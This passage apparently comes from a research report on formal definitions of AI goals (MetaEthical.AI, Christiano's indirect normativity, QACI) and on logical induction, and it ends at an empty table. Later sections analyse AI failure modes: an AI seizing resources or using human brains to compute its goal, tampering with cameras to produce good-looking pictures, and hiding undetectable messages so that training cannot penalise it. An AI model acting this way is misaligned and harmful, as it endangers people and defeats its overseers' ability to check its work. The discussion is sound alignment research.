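For the most part, exact rules give every expression a definite meaning. If a programmer calls a procedure named `rational` but has forgotten to write it, the computer stops with an error. It also stops if she gives a list of people to a procedure that can only add numbers. English has no such check, so Yudkowsky could leave "something complicated" in the middle of a definition. But setlX, the language Ku used, reports these errors only when a run reaches the faulty line, and nobody can run the whole program. Ku had tests for fewer than half of the procedures, so one of the others could still contain an undefined term.

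The claim that the program defines a function needs qualifying because the program relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. A program that returns the shortest description of a brain's behaviour only after confirming that it is the shortest will in general run forever, and by the rules of any programming language, a call that never returns has no value. We can still say what the call should return, but then we are reading it as mathematics rather than code. Ku, who treats the code as another notation for a philosophical theory, can read it this way.

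Defining a function of certain inputs also doesn't guarantee that the inputs exist. A programmer can easily write a program that takes a list of a county's dragons, with their dates of birth, and returns the age of the oldest. The program has no undefined terms or type errors, and the programmer can test it on invented lists, but none of this is evidence that dragons exist.

A deterministic program returns one output for each input, but that doesn't show that only one output is right. Suppose two decision algorithms tie as accounts of Mara's brain, and the program keeps whichever it finds first. If a programmer reverses the order of the search, the program will keep the other one and perhaps give the AI a different goal, even though both versions of the program are exact.

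A well-defined function does not prove that the notion it is meant to capture is coherent. Christiano's definition is about as exact as Ku's but contains no theory of value, only a person and a computer. If exactness were enough to show that "what people value" is a coherent notion, both definitions would show it, yet they might pick out different values. Christiano called his specification precise but denied that it was an adequate solution.

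A program that always returns a ranking will return one even for a man whose deepest standards contradict each other, by striking some compromise between them. We therefore can't tell from the ranking whether his standards fit together.

The target is coherent in a weaker sense, in that somebody has stated it without contradiction. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks idealized values are too vague to define at all. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* left the main step undefined, and Ku defined it.

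*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* repeats a saying that mathematics has rules but no goal, while philosophy has a goal but no rules. Ku gave a philosophical theory rules by writing it as code, but showing that its goal is still the one philosophers had takes a separate argument.

### Wishful names

The program's vocabulary makes it easy to skip that argument. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of several bad habits of his own field, including what he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine explains these as names that describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. "Understand" and "theorem" are examples, and McDermott wrote three pages on abuses of "is a". Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) contrasts such names with a neutral label, "G0034", and reports that the phrase came back into use through Melanie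 Mitchell's writing on AI models that reason in text.

G0034 is this report's label for the procedure that returns what *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls a brain's "rational utility function". It takes a tuple (an ordered list of mathematical objects) that an earlier procedure has matched to a brain. It simulates every way the brain might continue and weights each continuation based on three scores. Each continuation ends with a function, and G0034 combines these functions into one.

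If someone proposed that a superintelligent AI should do whatever G0034 ranks highest, anybody would ask why. Under the original names, the proposal is that the AI should do what people rationally value, and the question hardly comes up, even though the computer does the same thing in both cases. The names of the three scores have the same effect. "Optimality", for example, is a high score on another function in the same tuple, one that Ku calls a higher-order utility function.

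McDermott's warning applies less to Ku than to someone who labels a few lines of code UNDERSTAND without giving reasons for the name. Ku has reasons for each part of the procedure, and renaming it doesn't remove them. A procedure's results can also justify its name. If somebody renamed an addition procedure G0034, we would soon recognize it, because it turns 2 and 3 into 5, and we know independently that this is their sum. But nobody has seen the output of Ku's procedure for a real brain, and if we did, we would have no list of correct answers to compare it with.

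McDermott also criticizes researchers who act as though finding the faults in version I of a program were the same as having written version II. Ku's plan to make the utility functions cover gambles is sensible, and Ku had called the program an initial prototype. But the argument from exactness can rely only on the program that exists. That program was exact, but it didn't settle what an AI should do under uncertainty. A compiler couldn't have detected this gap, because it lay between what the code returned and what an agent needs.

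### "Name one function"

Critics of the 2019 program mostly looked for gaps in it. One reader expected it to contain functions that nobody knew how to compute, and wondered how many scientific breakthroughs it would take to map a brain to its rational self's values. Ku asked the reader, or anyone else, to point to a specific one.

The reader answered by quoting two comments from the program's main function, one about associating brain models with the decision algorithms they implement and the other about mapping each brain to its rational self's values. Without insisting that these steps were impossible to compute, the reader asked whether Ku was assuming that somebody already had emulations of a few mature human brains, so that the program could define their values by how they responded to various inputs. Ku replied, "Yeah, more or less".

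I think Ku was right on the narrow point. Given a complete model of the brain and an unlimited computer, the task in each comment becomes an enormous search that is easy to write down, though either one sounds like a research programme that could occupy a university for a century. Neuroscientists would need breakthroughs to do the same thing with far less computation.

However, the exchange left the larger question open, because Ku's challenge can only reveal functions that can't be computed. A rule that weighs the three scores wrongly is as easy to compute as one that weighs them correctly. A critic could agree that every function in the program except Kolmogorov complexity is computable and still think that the program computes the wrong thing.

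Ku describes the program as a scaffold with replaceable parts. Suppose a critic replaces Ku's account of reference with one on which a thought is about whatever usually causes it. The new program is as executable as the old one, and both pass every test of exactness. But if the two programs give the AI different goals, at least one of them is wrong about what people value. A program's executability is therefore weaker evidence that any one part is correct when the parts are easier to swap.

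Each component of a scaffold has to accept what the previous one produces, so anyone who proposes a theory of belief has to say what sort of object a belief is and what the next procedure can do with it. This can reveal connections that philosophers can miss for decades while working on preference and on voting. For example, fixing the problem with gambles affects both what the program extracts from brains and how it combines people's preferences.

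### What the definitions take as given

If the argument for coherence fails, the claim that only engineering remains depends on the definitions' primitives, the parts they take as given. There are four kinds: data that somebody supplies, rules of choice whose weights nothing determines, functions described only by the properties they should have, and work left to a simulated person. For each, we can ask whether providing it is any easier than saying what people value.

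Ku's definition takes a complete world model as an input. Supplying one is in one respect much easier than the original problem, because a world model makes predictions that we can check against observations. We can discover that a model has a planet in the wrong place, for example, without agreeing about ethics. But no one will ever have the complete model that Ku supposes, and it isn't clear that a machine inside the world could have one.

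Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses devices that act against any revealed prediction of their behaviour. An example would be a lamp that comes on if a predictor announces that it will stay off, and stays off if the predictor announces that it will come on. No announcement can be right, even from a being that knows the position of every particle. Such a being could predict the lamp correctly if it kept the prediction secret, but an AI acts on its predictions, and its actions may reveal them. Ku's causal models avoid the worst of this problem because they can leave the AI's action open and give the consequences of each option, but they can't be a single published forecast of everything.

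Somebody also has to make a moral choice about which brains go into the set `bs`, and accurate prediction won't show whether children or animals belong there. That choice is part of the original problem rather than an easier substitute for it.

The implementation criterion matches a brain with a decision algorithm, but its weights aren't fixed. The top levels of Ku's outline give no rate for trading compression against charity. For the man who says he wants to lose weight but eats cake every night, suppose the reading that he simply wants cake saves 1,000 bits and scores 0.6 for charity, while the reading that he wants to be thin but lacks willpower in the evenings saves 960 bits and scores 0.8. If we add the bits to the charity score times some number λ, the first reading wins when λ is below 200, and the second wins when it is above. If most brains give the same result for any λ between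 10 and 10,000, picking λ may be far easier than solving ethics. Otherwise, to choose λ we would have to know what some people really want, which is what λ was supposed to help us find out.

Leake and Persson rely heavily on functions that they assume exist and describe by their properties. QACI needs "some reasonable function" that encodes mathematical objects as strings of bits, a function that evaluates text as mathematics, a hash that takes a lot of computation, and a distribution that favours simple objects. A function that fits is sometimes easy to find. For the distribution, they require that every object get a positive probability and that the probabilities add up to 1. A distribution that gives 99 percent to one arbitrary object and divides the rest among the others meets both requirements, so they add that it should favour simplicity and count repeated information only once, and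 then sketch a construction.

The required properties can also be too strong for any evaluator to satisfy. The evaluator turns the text "1+2" into the number 3 and rejects the text "hello". Suppose its language could refer to the evaluator itself. Someone could then write a text that stands for 1 if the evaluator gives this very text the value 0, and for 0 otherwise. Any number the evaluator gave this text would be wrong. So either the language must be unable to describe its own evaluator, or the evaluator must reject some texts that look meaningful.

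The most ambitious item on the list is the AI, which Leake and Persson posit as a program that takes a scoring of actions and tries to return one with a high expected score. The program's type doesn't guarantee this, since a program that ignores the scoring and always returns the same action has the same type. The difficulty is in building a program that does try, which would be a large part of what AI safety researchers are looking for. Whether a posited function is easier than the original problem therefore varies from one function to the next, but the stated properties at least give people something to check a candidate against.

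Christiano's proposal leaves the extrapolation of values to a simulated person. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a response to it, argued that he had only formalized "the safe outsourcing of value extrapolation", without showing how anyone extrapolates a value. It proposed instead to find the decision procedure that human brains use, idealize it by the procedure's own criteria, and give the result to an AI. Finding the procedure would be a problem for neuroscience, and idealizing it would be a problem for the theory of reflective decisions. Ku's program later took much the same approach.

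Outsourcing is easier for the designers, who need a model of a brain but not a theory of ethics. The person inside the definition still has to solve the original problem, though with better tools and more time. She may do very well if philosophers have made slow progress because life is short and there are few of them. But if they lack a way to tell a good answer from a bad one, she could spend a million years producing answers and be no surer which to return, unless time is all she needs to find such a method.

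### "Better explanation for whom?"

Ku and Charlie Steiner also discussed the weights in Ku's implementation criterion under the 2021 talk. Steiner wanted to treat preferences as part of *our model* of a human, not as something in the human. An AI could then infer them from all kinds of data about people, and it would only need to predict facts on a human scale, without following every neuron.

Ku answered that a practical AI might well use such data and various shortcuts, but that it needs an accurate concept of what the shortcuts approximate. Ku also suspected a deeper worry, that beliefs and wishes don't really exist in the world, but didn't share it. As a functionalist, Ku holds that a physical state counts as a wish if it plays the right role in the system, "in which case the intentional states are real". Similarly, a physical description of a piece of metal doesn't include the concept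 of a key, but whether the metal opens a particular door is still a fact.

Which role is the right one, though, depends on which account of a person is the better explanation, so Steiner asked, "better explanation for whom?" Laplace's demon, a being that can predict everything from physics, does not need to refer to wishes. The discussion ends without an answer from Ku.

The program's requirement of compression applies even to the demon, so its result does not depend on who runs it. But the choice of compression as the standard remains unexplained, and functionalism doesn't explain it. Once we specify which roles matter and how to break ties, it is an objective fact whether a brain plays those roles. But the two-state brain with the button could be read as wanting warmth or as wanting cold, and each reading assigns it a good set of roles.

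Steiner would want the demon to model him by his own standards for attributing minds. This looks circular, since the demon has to interpret Steiner before it can know what his standards are. It might search for an interpretation that would be selected by the standards it attributes to him. There could be several such interpretations, or none.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system "is" an agent. A commenter replied that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. If so, facts about wishes are no more observer-dependent than facts about tables. Ku's best response may be an argument Ku made elsewhere about consciousness, that we need a compelling reason to interpret people as speaking falsely nearly all the time if we can also interpret them as often speaking the truth. People constantly talk about what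 they want, so by this principle wants exist. The principle is less helpful for choosing between two interpretations that both make most of this talk true.

### From a theory of meaning to a claim about what is right

Even if Ku settled all these choices and the resulting theory of what people's thoughts are about were well supported, we might not be able to learn from it what an AI should do. Hambly and Yeo argue in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* that such a theory can't teach anyone ethics.

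Their main example is the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that a word refers to whatever regulates our use of it in a way that brings what we say with the word closer to being true of that thing over time. Suppose the property of satisfying desires as far as possible regulates our use of "right" in this way. Then "x is right" attributes this property to x. The sentence is true if and only if x has the property, so x *is* right if and only if it satisfies desires as far as possible. The argument is valid, and it derives a moral theory from a theory of what words refer to and a fact about usage.

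Hambly and Yeo don't dispute the logic, but they give three grounds for denying that the argument transmits justification. In their view, a person's reasons for believing the premises do not become new reasons for believing the conclusion.

People are firmly disposed not to accept that a property matters morally until they have checked, whether by looking at particular cases, judging the property directly, or adjusting their principles and judgements until the two fit. Boyd's argument includes no such check. A theory of what people mean by "right" ought to respect how they think about rightness, including this disposition, so good work on the theory also gives us a reason to distrust his argument.

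A second ground is that theories of this kind gain support by making ordinary moral judgements come out true. Hambly and Yeo give the example of a zoo visitor who sees animals that look like zebras, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not mules with painted stripes. The animals' appearance can't support this last claim, because the visitor had to assume it to trust their appearance. In the same way, somebody who assumes certain moral judgements to support a theory of meaning can't then use the theory to support those judgements.

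The theory may also be an unnecessary step. If Jones kicks a ball between two white posts, we may infer that he has scored and therefore that a game is in progress. But the kick is evidence of a game even if the referee disallows the goal. Hambly and Yeo think that moral judgements also support a moral conclusion directly, whether or not they support a theory of meaning.

Ku's reasoning fits the pattern. The program identifies the standards we appeal to when we decide what to value, and by unfolding them, Ku says, "we arrive at what we should do". However, Hambly and Yeo allow a possible partial exception for theories like Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's, in which "right" refers to whatever fits people's commonplaces about rightness. If these are the commonplaces people hold today, all three objections apply. If they are the ones that would survive debate and critical reflection, the theory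 may avoid the first two, because the reflection can include the missing check.

Ku's theory resembles this second version in that it simulates people as they reflect, but its program also gives weight to likely continuations in which a person never reflects. Hambly and Yeo cite a case of Neil Sinhababu's in which anti-egalitarian influences become increasingly entrenched in a community's moral views. One theory interprets "right" through the community's whole tradition, so the word could come to refer to entrenching the advantage of the rich. Ku's program would give some weight to unreflective futures of that sort.

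Hambly and Yeo consider someone who hears from an oracle that a certain theory of meaning is true. They allow that this person may rely on the theory without checking anything, but only because the oracle must have checked. Ku's program describes people who would check, but nobody has run it, so that checking has not been done. An AI that could somehow evaluate the definition might learn something about ethics from the result. But its designers have to decide beforehand whether to build it, and they have only their own moral judgement and whatever supports the theory to go on.

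People who define values in code could easily mislead themselves. Suppose they try several weightings and keep the one under which a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes rationally prefers to quit. The program's output then gives them no new reason to think he should quit, because they chose the weights to get that result.

None of this makes Ku's theory false. Hambly and Yeo confine their argument to what people can learn from such theories, and they note that the zebra problem arises only when a theory is supported by its fit with moral judgements. A visitor who identified the animals by their sound would have evidence that they were not painted mules. The equivalent for MetaEthical.AI would be support from outside ethics, such as the program correctly identifying what people believe about the weather. The detour objection also seems weaker for an AI than for a philosopher, because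 an AI may face situations so strange that people have no judgements about them to appeal to directly.

Ku has proposed making the AI show its work and solve unrelated philosophical problems. The designers would need problems whose answers they could recognize as correct, and philosophy has few of those.

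## How an AI could pursue a goal it cannot compute

A designer who was satisfied with one of these definitions would still have to get an AI to act on it, and no AI will ever run Ku's program or follow Christiano's simulated person to the end of her reflections. Defenders of such definitions reply that an AI whose goal is "whatever this program would output, given enough time" only needs beliefs about the output, and that people often have beliefs about mathematical claims that no one has proved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although Zhang had not proved that.

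*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). We can know a lot about that number without calculating it. If N is 2^(2^100), a standard theorem gives N/ln N as an estimate, with an error of only about one part in 10^30. But nobody knows whether the number is even or odd, so a sensible person would be about 50 percent confident of either. An AI might be in a similar position with U. It could be nearly certain that a world full of torture scores badly and have no idea how U ranks two pleasant worlds.

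Christiano relied on this, arguing that if the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will know to avoid whatever people suspect would be bad according to U. He thought the AI would only have to understand roughly what happens in the definition.

### A decision that depends on a program's output

Suppose an AI can either flood a valley to make a reservoir or leave the valley alone. The better choice depends on whether a program outputs 1 or 0. The output might be the verdict of Christiano's simulated person on whether the reservoir is worth losing the valley. The AI has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that the output is 1.

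| Action | Value if the output is 1 | Value if the output is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Leave it alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the AI has to choose now, it floods the valley. If it could learn the output first, it would flood the valley in the first case and leave the valley alone in the second, for an average of 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 6 = 8.8. Learning the output is therefore worth up to 1.8 to it.

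The AI cannot obtain the answer, but it might spend an hour running a crude model of the person that gives the right output 80 percent of the time. The model will output 1 with probability 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.62. The AI's credence that the right output is 1 then rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and it floods the valley for an average value of 9.0. With probability 0.38 the model outputs 0, the credence falls to about 0.37, and the AI leaves the valley alone for a value of 6. The overall average is 7.88, so the evidence is worth 0.88. The AI should run the model if the hour of computing lowers the value by 0.5, but it should flood the valley at once if the hour lowers the value by 1.

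The AI never runs the full program in this example. But it needs the figures of 0.7 and 80 percent, which the usual theory of probability can't provide.

### Prices for mathematical claims

We can be unsure what a computer will output because we don't know its input, which may depend on a coin toss we didn't see. We can also be unsure because we haven't had time to work out the result, even though we know the program and the input. This second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it by thinking alone.

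The laws of probability do not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement implies that it is a 7, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect consistency with a weaker demand, which they explain using a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell shares on a given day. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents even after the proof is out. A trader who buys a share every day then gains 50 cents a day for ever, and she can never lose more than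 she spent before the proof appeared. She exploits the market, which means that her possible losses have a limit and her possible gains do not. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that a program can run efficiently exploits its prices. ("Efficiently" means in polynomial time, so that the work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this requirement. On each day n, it merges a growing list of traders into one fund, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which the fund's trades that day can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever the truth is. The fund can therefore never make more than a dollar in total. No trader can exploit the market, because if one could, the fund would exploit it too.

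A trader can correct a sentence's price without knowing whether the sentence is true. Suppose the theorem prover proves that at least one of two sentences is true, and they cost 20 and 30 cents. Anyone can buy both for 50 cents and be sure of getting at least a dollar.

The most useful guarantee is that a logical inductor learns to predict claims before they are proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and take one day to run on the first input, ten days on the second, a hundred on the third and so on. Proving the claim for the nth input may require running the program, yet a logical inductor comes to give that claim a probability close to 1 by day n. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the claims at low prices and profit when they were proved. Where no efficient method finds a pattern, the inductor settles on the right frequency,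 such as 10 percent for the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

A utility is a number rather than a true or false sentence, so the AI needs an average. For an unknown number X between 0 and 1, the paper defines

E_n(X) = Σ (1/n) · P_n(X > i/n),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and P_n is the price on day n. Suppose that on day 4 the prices are 1 for "U is above 0", 0.9 for "U is above ¼", 0.6 for "U is above ½" and 0.3 for "U is above ¾". Then E_4(U) = (1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/4 = 0.7. An AI could calculate such an estimate for each of its options and take the one with the highest.

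### Why guarantees in the limit may come too late

Most of these theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. A logical inductor can have any prices for the first billion days, because changing the prices on finitely many days does not stop it from being a logical inductor. So theorems about the limit give no assurance to an AI that has to decide about a valley on day 1,000 about its estimate of 0.7.

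There is also no general way to compute how long it takes for a provable sentence's price to get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose a program could name, for every provable sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also searching, across all ε, for a price at or below 1 − ε after the named day. If the sentence is provable, the first search finds a proof and the second finds nothing. If it isn't, the price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds for some ε. One of the two searches therefore always ends. But no program can decide provability in general, just as none can solve the halting problem, so no program can name these days.

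Even with infinite time, an AI might not be able to work out a goal whose definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, because many true statements about the complexity of long strings have no proof. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence that its theory can neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. So if Ku's program chooses between two accounts of a brain by picking the one with the shorter description, the AI may never become certain which one that is, even if there is a right answer.

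The reservoir example also assumed that the AI can decide what to think about. The paper's algorithm has no procedure for choosing which questions to work on, and Garrabrant and colleagues know of no obvious way to direct it to a particular one. It would not calculate that an hour spent on the crude model is worth 0.88.

Christiano's U is a single fixed number, which creates a further difficulty. To choose between actions, the AI has to ask what that number would be if its own program gave a different output than it actually does. That is a question about a mathematical impossibility, like asking in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A mathematician could have given a sensible answer then, but once the theorem was proved in 1994, logic alone permitted any answer, including that 1 = 2. The paper predicts that logical inductors will handle such questions reasonably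 until the relevant proof is found, but it contains no theorem showing this.

"Logical Induction" presents its algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's is also useless in practice, but it works as many successful forecasting methods do, by consulting many experts and rewarding those who do well. The paper's algorithm establishes that accurate beliefs about calculations too long to run are possible in principle, which was not obvious. It does not establish that an AI's beliefs about one particular definition of values would be good enough.

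### The hash argument

Wei Dai objected to the step from "people can reason about U" to "an AI as capable as people can reason about U". In Christiano's definition, the simulated person comes from a search for a model that fits recordings of a real brain. Dai replaced the recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a code from which nobody can recover the recordings except by trying one candidate after another. His version of the definition first tries every possible set of recordings until one matches the hash. If the hash is long enough to rule out accidental matches, this search finds the original recordings, and the rest of the definition runs as before.

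The new definition therefore picks out the same person and the same U. We still know that torture probably scores badly, because we know whose brain the designers recorded. The AI cannot learn this from the formula, because even if the recordings were only 300 bits long, it would have about 10^90 candidates to try. A logical inductor would presumably treat claims about the hidden recordings much as it treats claims about distant digits of π.

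Dai had noticed that people know where the definition came from and the AI might not. Two definitions can have the same output, yet a limited reasoner can learn far more from one than from the other. The proof that a definition is correct for an unlimited computer can't show this difference, because such a computer could go through all 10^90 candidates.

As a fallback, Christiano suggested that an AI that can't do the reasoning itself could notice that people are good at predicting other people, and either borrow their methods or ask them. Dai answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow those methods. Dai found it implausible that an AI could build one with its initial computing power, even with the original recordings in plain form, but claimed no strong argument for this. Dai also questioned what the AI would ask and how we could answer, since nobody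 knows how to formalize "torture".

The second half of this reply holds up better today than the first. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people think of torture by reading what they write, without emulating anyone's brain. They can also ask questions in English. But an AI that knows what people think of torture still has to connect this to a formula about brain recordings and an ideal computer.

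An AI that cannot compute U could still learn about it by investigating how the formula was made. If it finds the recordings on an old disk in the designers' laboratory, it can quickly calculate their hash and see that it matches. If the disk is lost, it might find a laboratory notebook that names the volunteer, and conclude that U is probably what a person like her would choose. Dai's argument concerns what the AI can learn "from the formal definition of U alone", but an AI with cameras and an internet connection has more evidence to use. This works only if the AI treats observations of the physical world as evidence about mathematics. Christiano called this the sketchy part of his proposal, and wanted to check whether particular versions of updateless decision theory would draw such inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a logical inductor could trade in claims about a webcam's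 images as well as in theorems, but they did not develop the idea.

### Seizing resources to find out

An AI may be able to reason about a program without running it and still prefer to run it. One reader of Christiano's post warned that the AI might "eat the universe" if computing the answer took that many resources. Another added that it might use people's brains for the calculation if they were convenient.

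The reservoir example shows why an AI would have an incentive to acquire more computing power. Knowing the output was worth up to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the scale measures a valley, that justifies some computing time. If it measures the whole future, 1.8 might justify covering a planet in computers. But U also determines how bad covering the planet would be. An AI that is already confident that, under U, killing people is very bad will count their deaths as an enormous loss compared with the information gained, and will look for its computers elsewhere. An AI that knows nothing about U except that more computing would help has no such reason to hold back.

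In the same discussion, participants coined the term *eventually-Friendly AI* for a machine whose goal is correct but very hard to work out. Because of this difficulty, the machine starts by collecting power and resources, which are useful for nearly any goal, and learns only later what its own goal requires. By then it may have destroyed what the goal requires it to protect. It may also never learn what the goal requires, and use up the universe without producing anything of value.

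Another participant was less worried. Christiano's AI cares directly only about the number a calculation produces. An AI clever enough to see that taking over our world would raise that number is probably also clever enough to see that it should do so without destroying anything. The participant thought an AI with realistic computing power would more likely fail to do anything at all.

This reassurance seems premature, because the second of the two insights is harder to reach. Almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources, so the AI can discover that reason knowing almost nothing about U. To see why it should spare the people who live on those resources, it has to know something about U in particular. With the hashed definition and no outside clues, it could reach the first insight but not the second.

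Someone pointed out that Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition might be equally slow to work out. The reply was that other designs could start with at least some understanding of human values, whereas Christiano's leaves all of that understanding to the simulated person. An AI would be safer with a rough list of things not to do in the meantime, but its designers would have to write the list, which is the kind of direct specification they had hoped to avoid.

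### Goals that allow training

Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano later argued about whether anyone could build an AI to pursue such a goal. Some years before PreDCA, Kosoy wanted to define an AI's goal as the utility function that best explains a given person as an intelligent agent. She thought this was more feasible than Christiano's definition because of the complexity classes involved, which group problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size.

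Her argument used what she calls an optimal predictor, a program whose estimates of a function are about as good as any efficient program can make. Every function has an optimal predictor, but for most functions it needs "advice", extra information that its builders must supply, and obtaining the advice can take as much computation as calculating the function. An AI with an arbitrarily difficult goal could therefore exist, but nobody could build it with reasonable resources.

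Some functions need no advice because their builders can produce examples together with the answers. Factoring a large number is hard, but a teacher can create any number of factoring exercises by multiplying pairs of primes. Kosoy calls such functions *generatable*. She hoped that inferring people's values was generatable too. A trainer could invent many artificial agents, give each a known utility function, and let the AI practise inferring that function from the agent's behaviour before trying to infer humans' values. Christiano's U, by contrast, comes from an immensely long simulation with no known structure that would help a predictor.

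Christiano objected that learning to predict U does not teach an AI to maximize it. Suppose somebody dislikes pictures that contain hidden messages, and the messages are so well hidden that no efficient program can detect them. If one picture in a thousand contains a message, the best efficient predictor gives every picture a 0.001 probability of containing one. A policy that hides a message in every picture then gets the same score as one that never does, so training favors neither.

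Kosoy agreed that generatable functions were not enough. The trainer also has to be able to present a situation, wait for the AI's action, and then estimate how good it was. She thought her scheme would usually meet this condition, since the trainer has chosen the artificial agent's utility function and can apply it to whatever the AI does. Christiano doubted this, because a trainer with a written rule against hidden messages may still be unable to find them.

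Christiano also thought that the artificial agents would have to be as sophisticated as people. An AI that can't solve Sudoku puzzles can still tell that humans solve them, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. It would notice that artificial agents who fail at Sudoku are not like humans. Kosoy suggested that the trainer generate each puzzle together with its solution and give the solution to the artificial agent. Christiano replied that this doesn't work for every problem, because puzzles built around a solution can look different from naturally occurring ones. He expected powerful AI to exist before anybody could simulate something like a human.

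But Christiano did not think abstract goals were hopeless, since people can pursue them. He said a person could try "to the best of their abilities" to maximize the result of an elaborate process of reflection that she could never simulate. She would need to be really good only at things that matter in the short run, such as gathering resources. Kosoy thought people can do this only for special goals. She argued that mathematicians' hunches come from experience with statements that have short proofs or refutations, and would be very poor for arbitrary statements.

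Neither proved the other wrong, and the example of the determined person is less reassuring than Christiano made it sound. She is good at gathering resources and does her best with the rest, which is how the eventually-Friendly AI behaves in its dangerous phase. She is safe because she starts with ordinary human decency. Kosoy's classes don't settle much in practice either. As she acknowledged, a program whose running time is n² plus a constant larger than the number of atoms in the universe still counts as efficient by Kosoy's definition. An AI with a goal of that kind might take longer to become useful than anyone could wait.

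### Questions an AI should be able to answer

Christiano came to share part of Dai's original doubt. His 2012 definition was meant to be precise in the sense that it was code that would output the utility if someone ran it for a very long time. When Dai asked why he had since proposed a different definition, Christiano said it wasn't clear whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about such an abstract one. He also worried, though less, that hypothetical people in a very strange situation might reach bad conclusions.

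The new version comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and others. It considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions that lead to pictures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The AI's predictive model may include this tampering even though no picture shows it, and the report is about how to train the AI to report such facts.

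If that problem were solved, people could ask the AI clear factual questions about what its plans would lead to. "How good are the consequences?" is not such a question, so Christiano proposed to assemble the answer from easier ones. A person in 2028 only has to say whether 2029 is going well and whether she trusts the people of 2029 to judge 2030. They do the same in turn, so she never has to judge the year 2100 herself. The AI has to predict roughly what such people would want, which it should be good at, and what will happen in the world, which any AI that seeks power has to predict anyway. The people in the chain are ordinary people living in the real world under the AI's protection, and ideally none of them could tell that they were helping to define a utility function.

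This gives up on having the AI learn about mathematics by studying the world. Christiano wrote that realistic methods would probably not extract mathematical facts that are too complex for people to derive and can be learned only through correlations between mathematics and the physical world. The laboratory notebook in the hash example provides such a correlation.

Dai doubted that the new questions were all easy. The chain may lead to people in a future the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI that seeks power doesn't need to understand unlikely futures. Those people will also be busy with their own lives. Christiano answered that the AI would only ask them what they want for their own future, and that he wanted them to be as similar as possible to the people who will really exist.

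He found a harder problem himself. Suppose people in one possible future realize that the AI made a bad mistake ten years earlier. If they report it, the AI will prefer a different future and they will never exist, so they might keep quiet. He didn't see how to handle this, though he thought other ways of defining values had the same problem in a worse form.

The 2012 definition was code that nobody could run, but its meaning did not depend on whether the AI was honest. The later definition is useful only if somebody finds a way to get honest answers from an AI. Until then it is incomplete, and more computing power would not complete it.

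### A right goal first, then a good enough agent

Tamsin Leake works in the opposite direction. In an account of Orthogonal's strategy, Leake proposes first finding a fully mathematical goal that an unbounded mathematical oracle, if given it, would pursue by taking desirable actions. Researchers would then design an AI with limited computing power that pursues this goal well enough to act satisfactorily. QACI is the organization's best candidate for the goal.

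Leake favors a mathematical formula as the goal because it means the same to every later version of an AI that improves itself. A goal that refers to a concept in the AI's present model of the world may lose its meaning when the model changes, as the temperature goal did in de Blanc's example when atoms disappeared from physics. Leake believes we could not stay confident in any goal other than a formula once an AI had become vastly more capable than we are.

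The advantage is smaller than it looks because an AI acts on its *beliefs* about the formula, and these could change as drastically as a theory of physics. It might be 90 percent sure this year that QACI favours one action and 90 percent sure next year that it favours another. But the formula still has a correct answer, and more computing power should generally bring the AI's beliefs closer to it.

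Leake calls such a goal "eventually aligned", meaning that it is safe above some level of capability, while the goals of other designs may be safe only below some level. The designers must make sure that the AI they launch is already above that level. Leake mentions this requirement in a parenthesis, but an eventually-Friendly AI is dangerous only before it reaches that level. An oracle has no such period, so a proof about the oracle can't be used to work out how long the period lasts for a real machine.

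Logical induction offers no general way to find out either, because the time by which its beliefs become accurate is uncomputable. This result rules out only a single method that works for all sentences, so a bound may well exist for one particular definition. To use such a bound, somebody would have to show that a specific AI's beliefs about QACI are already accurate enough at launch, at least about actions it could not undo.

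## Whether an ideal that cannot be computed can guide a limited reasoner

Leake's plan is to define what an unlimited oracle should pursue and then build a limited machine that pursues it well enough. This assumes that a standard can guide a machine or its designers even if no machine can meet it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, accept this only if the ideal is at least limit computable, because they consider theoretical answers about how to learn and act "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice".

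### Levels of uncomputability

The condition comes from the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how many times one has to alternate between "there is" and "for every" to state them in terms a program can check.

| Question about a program | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
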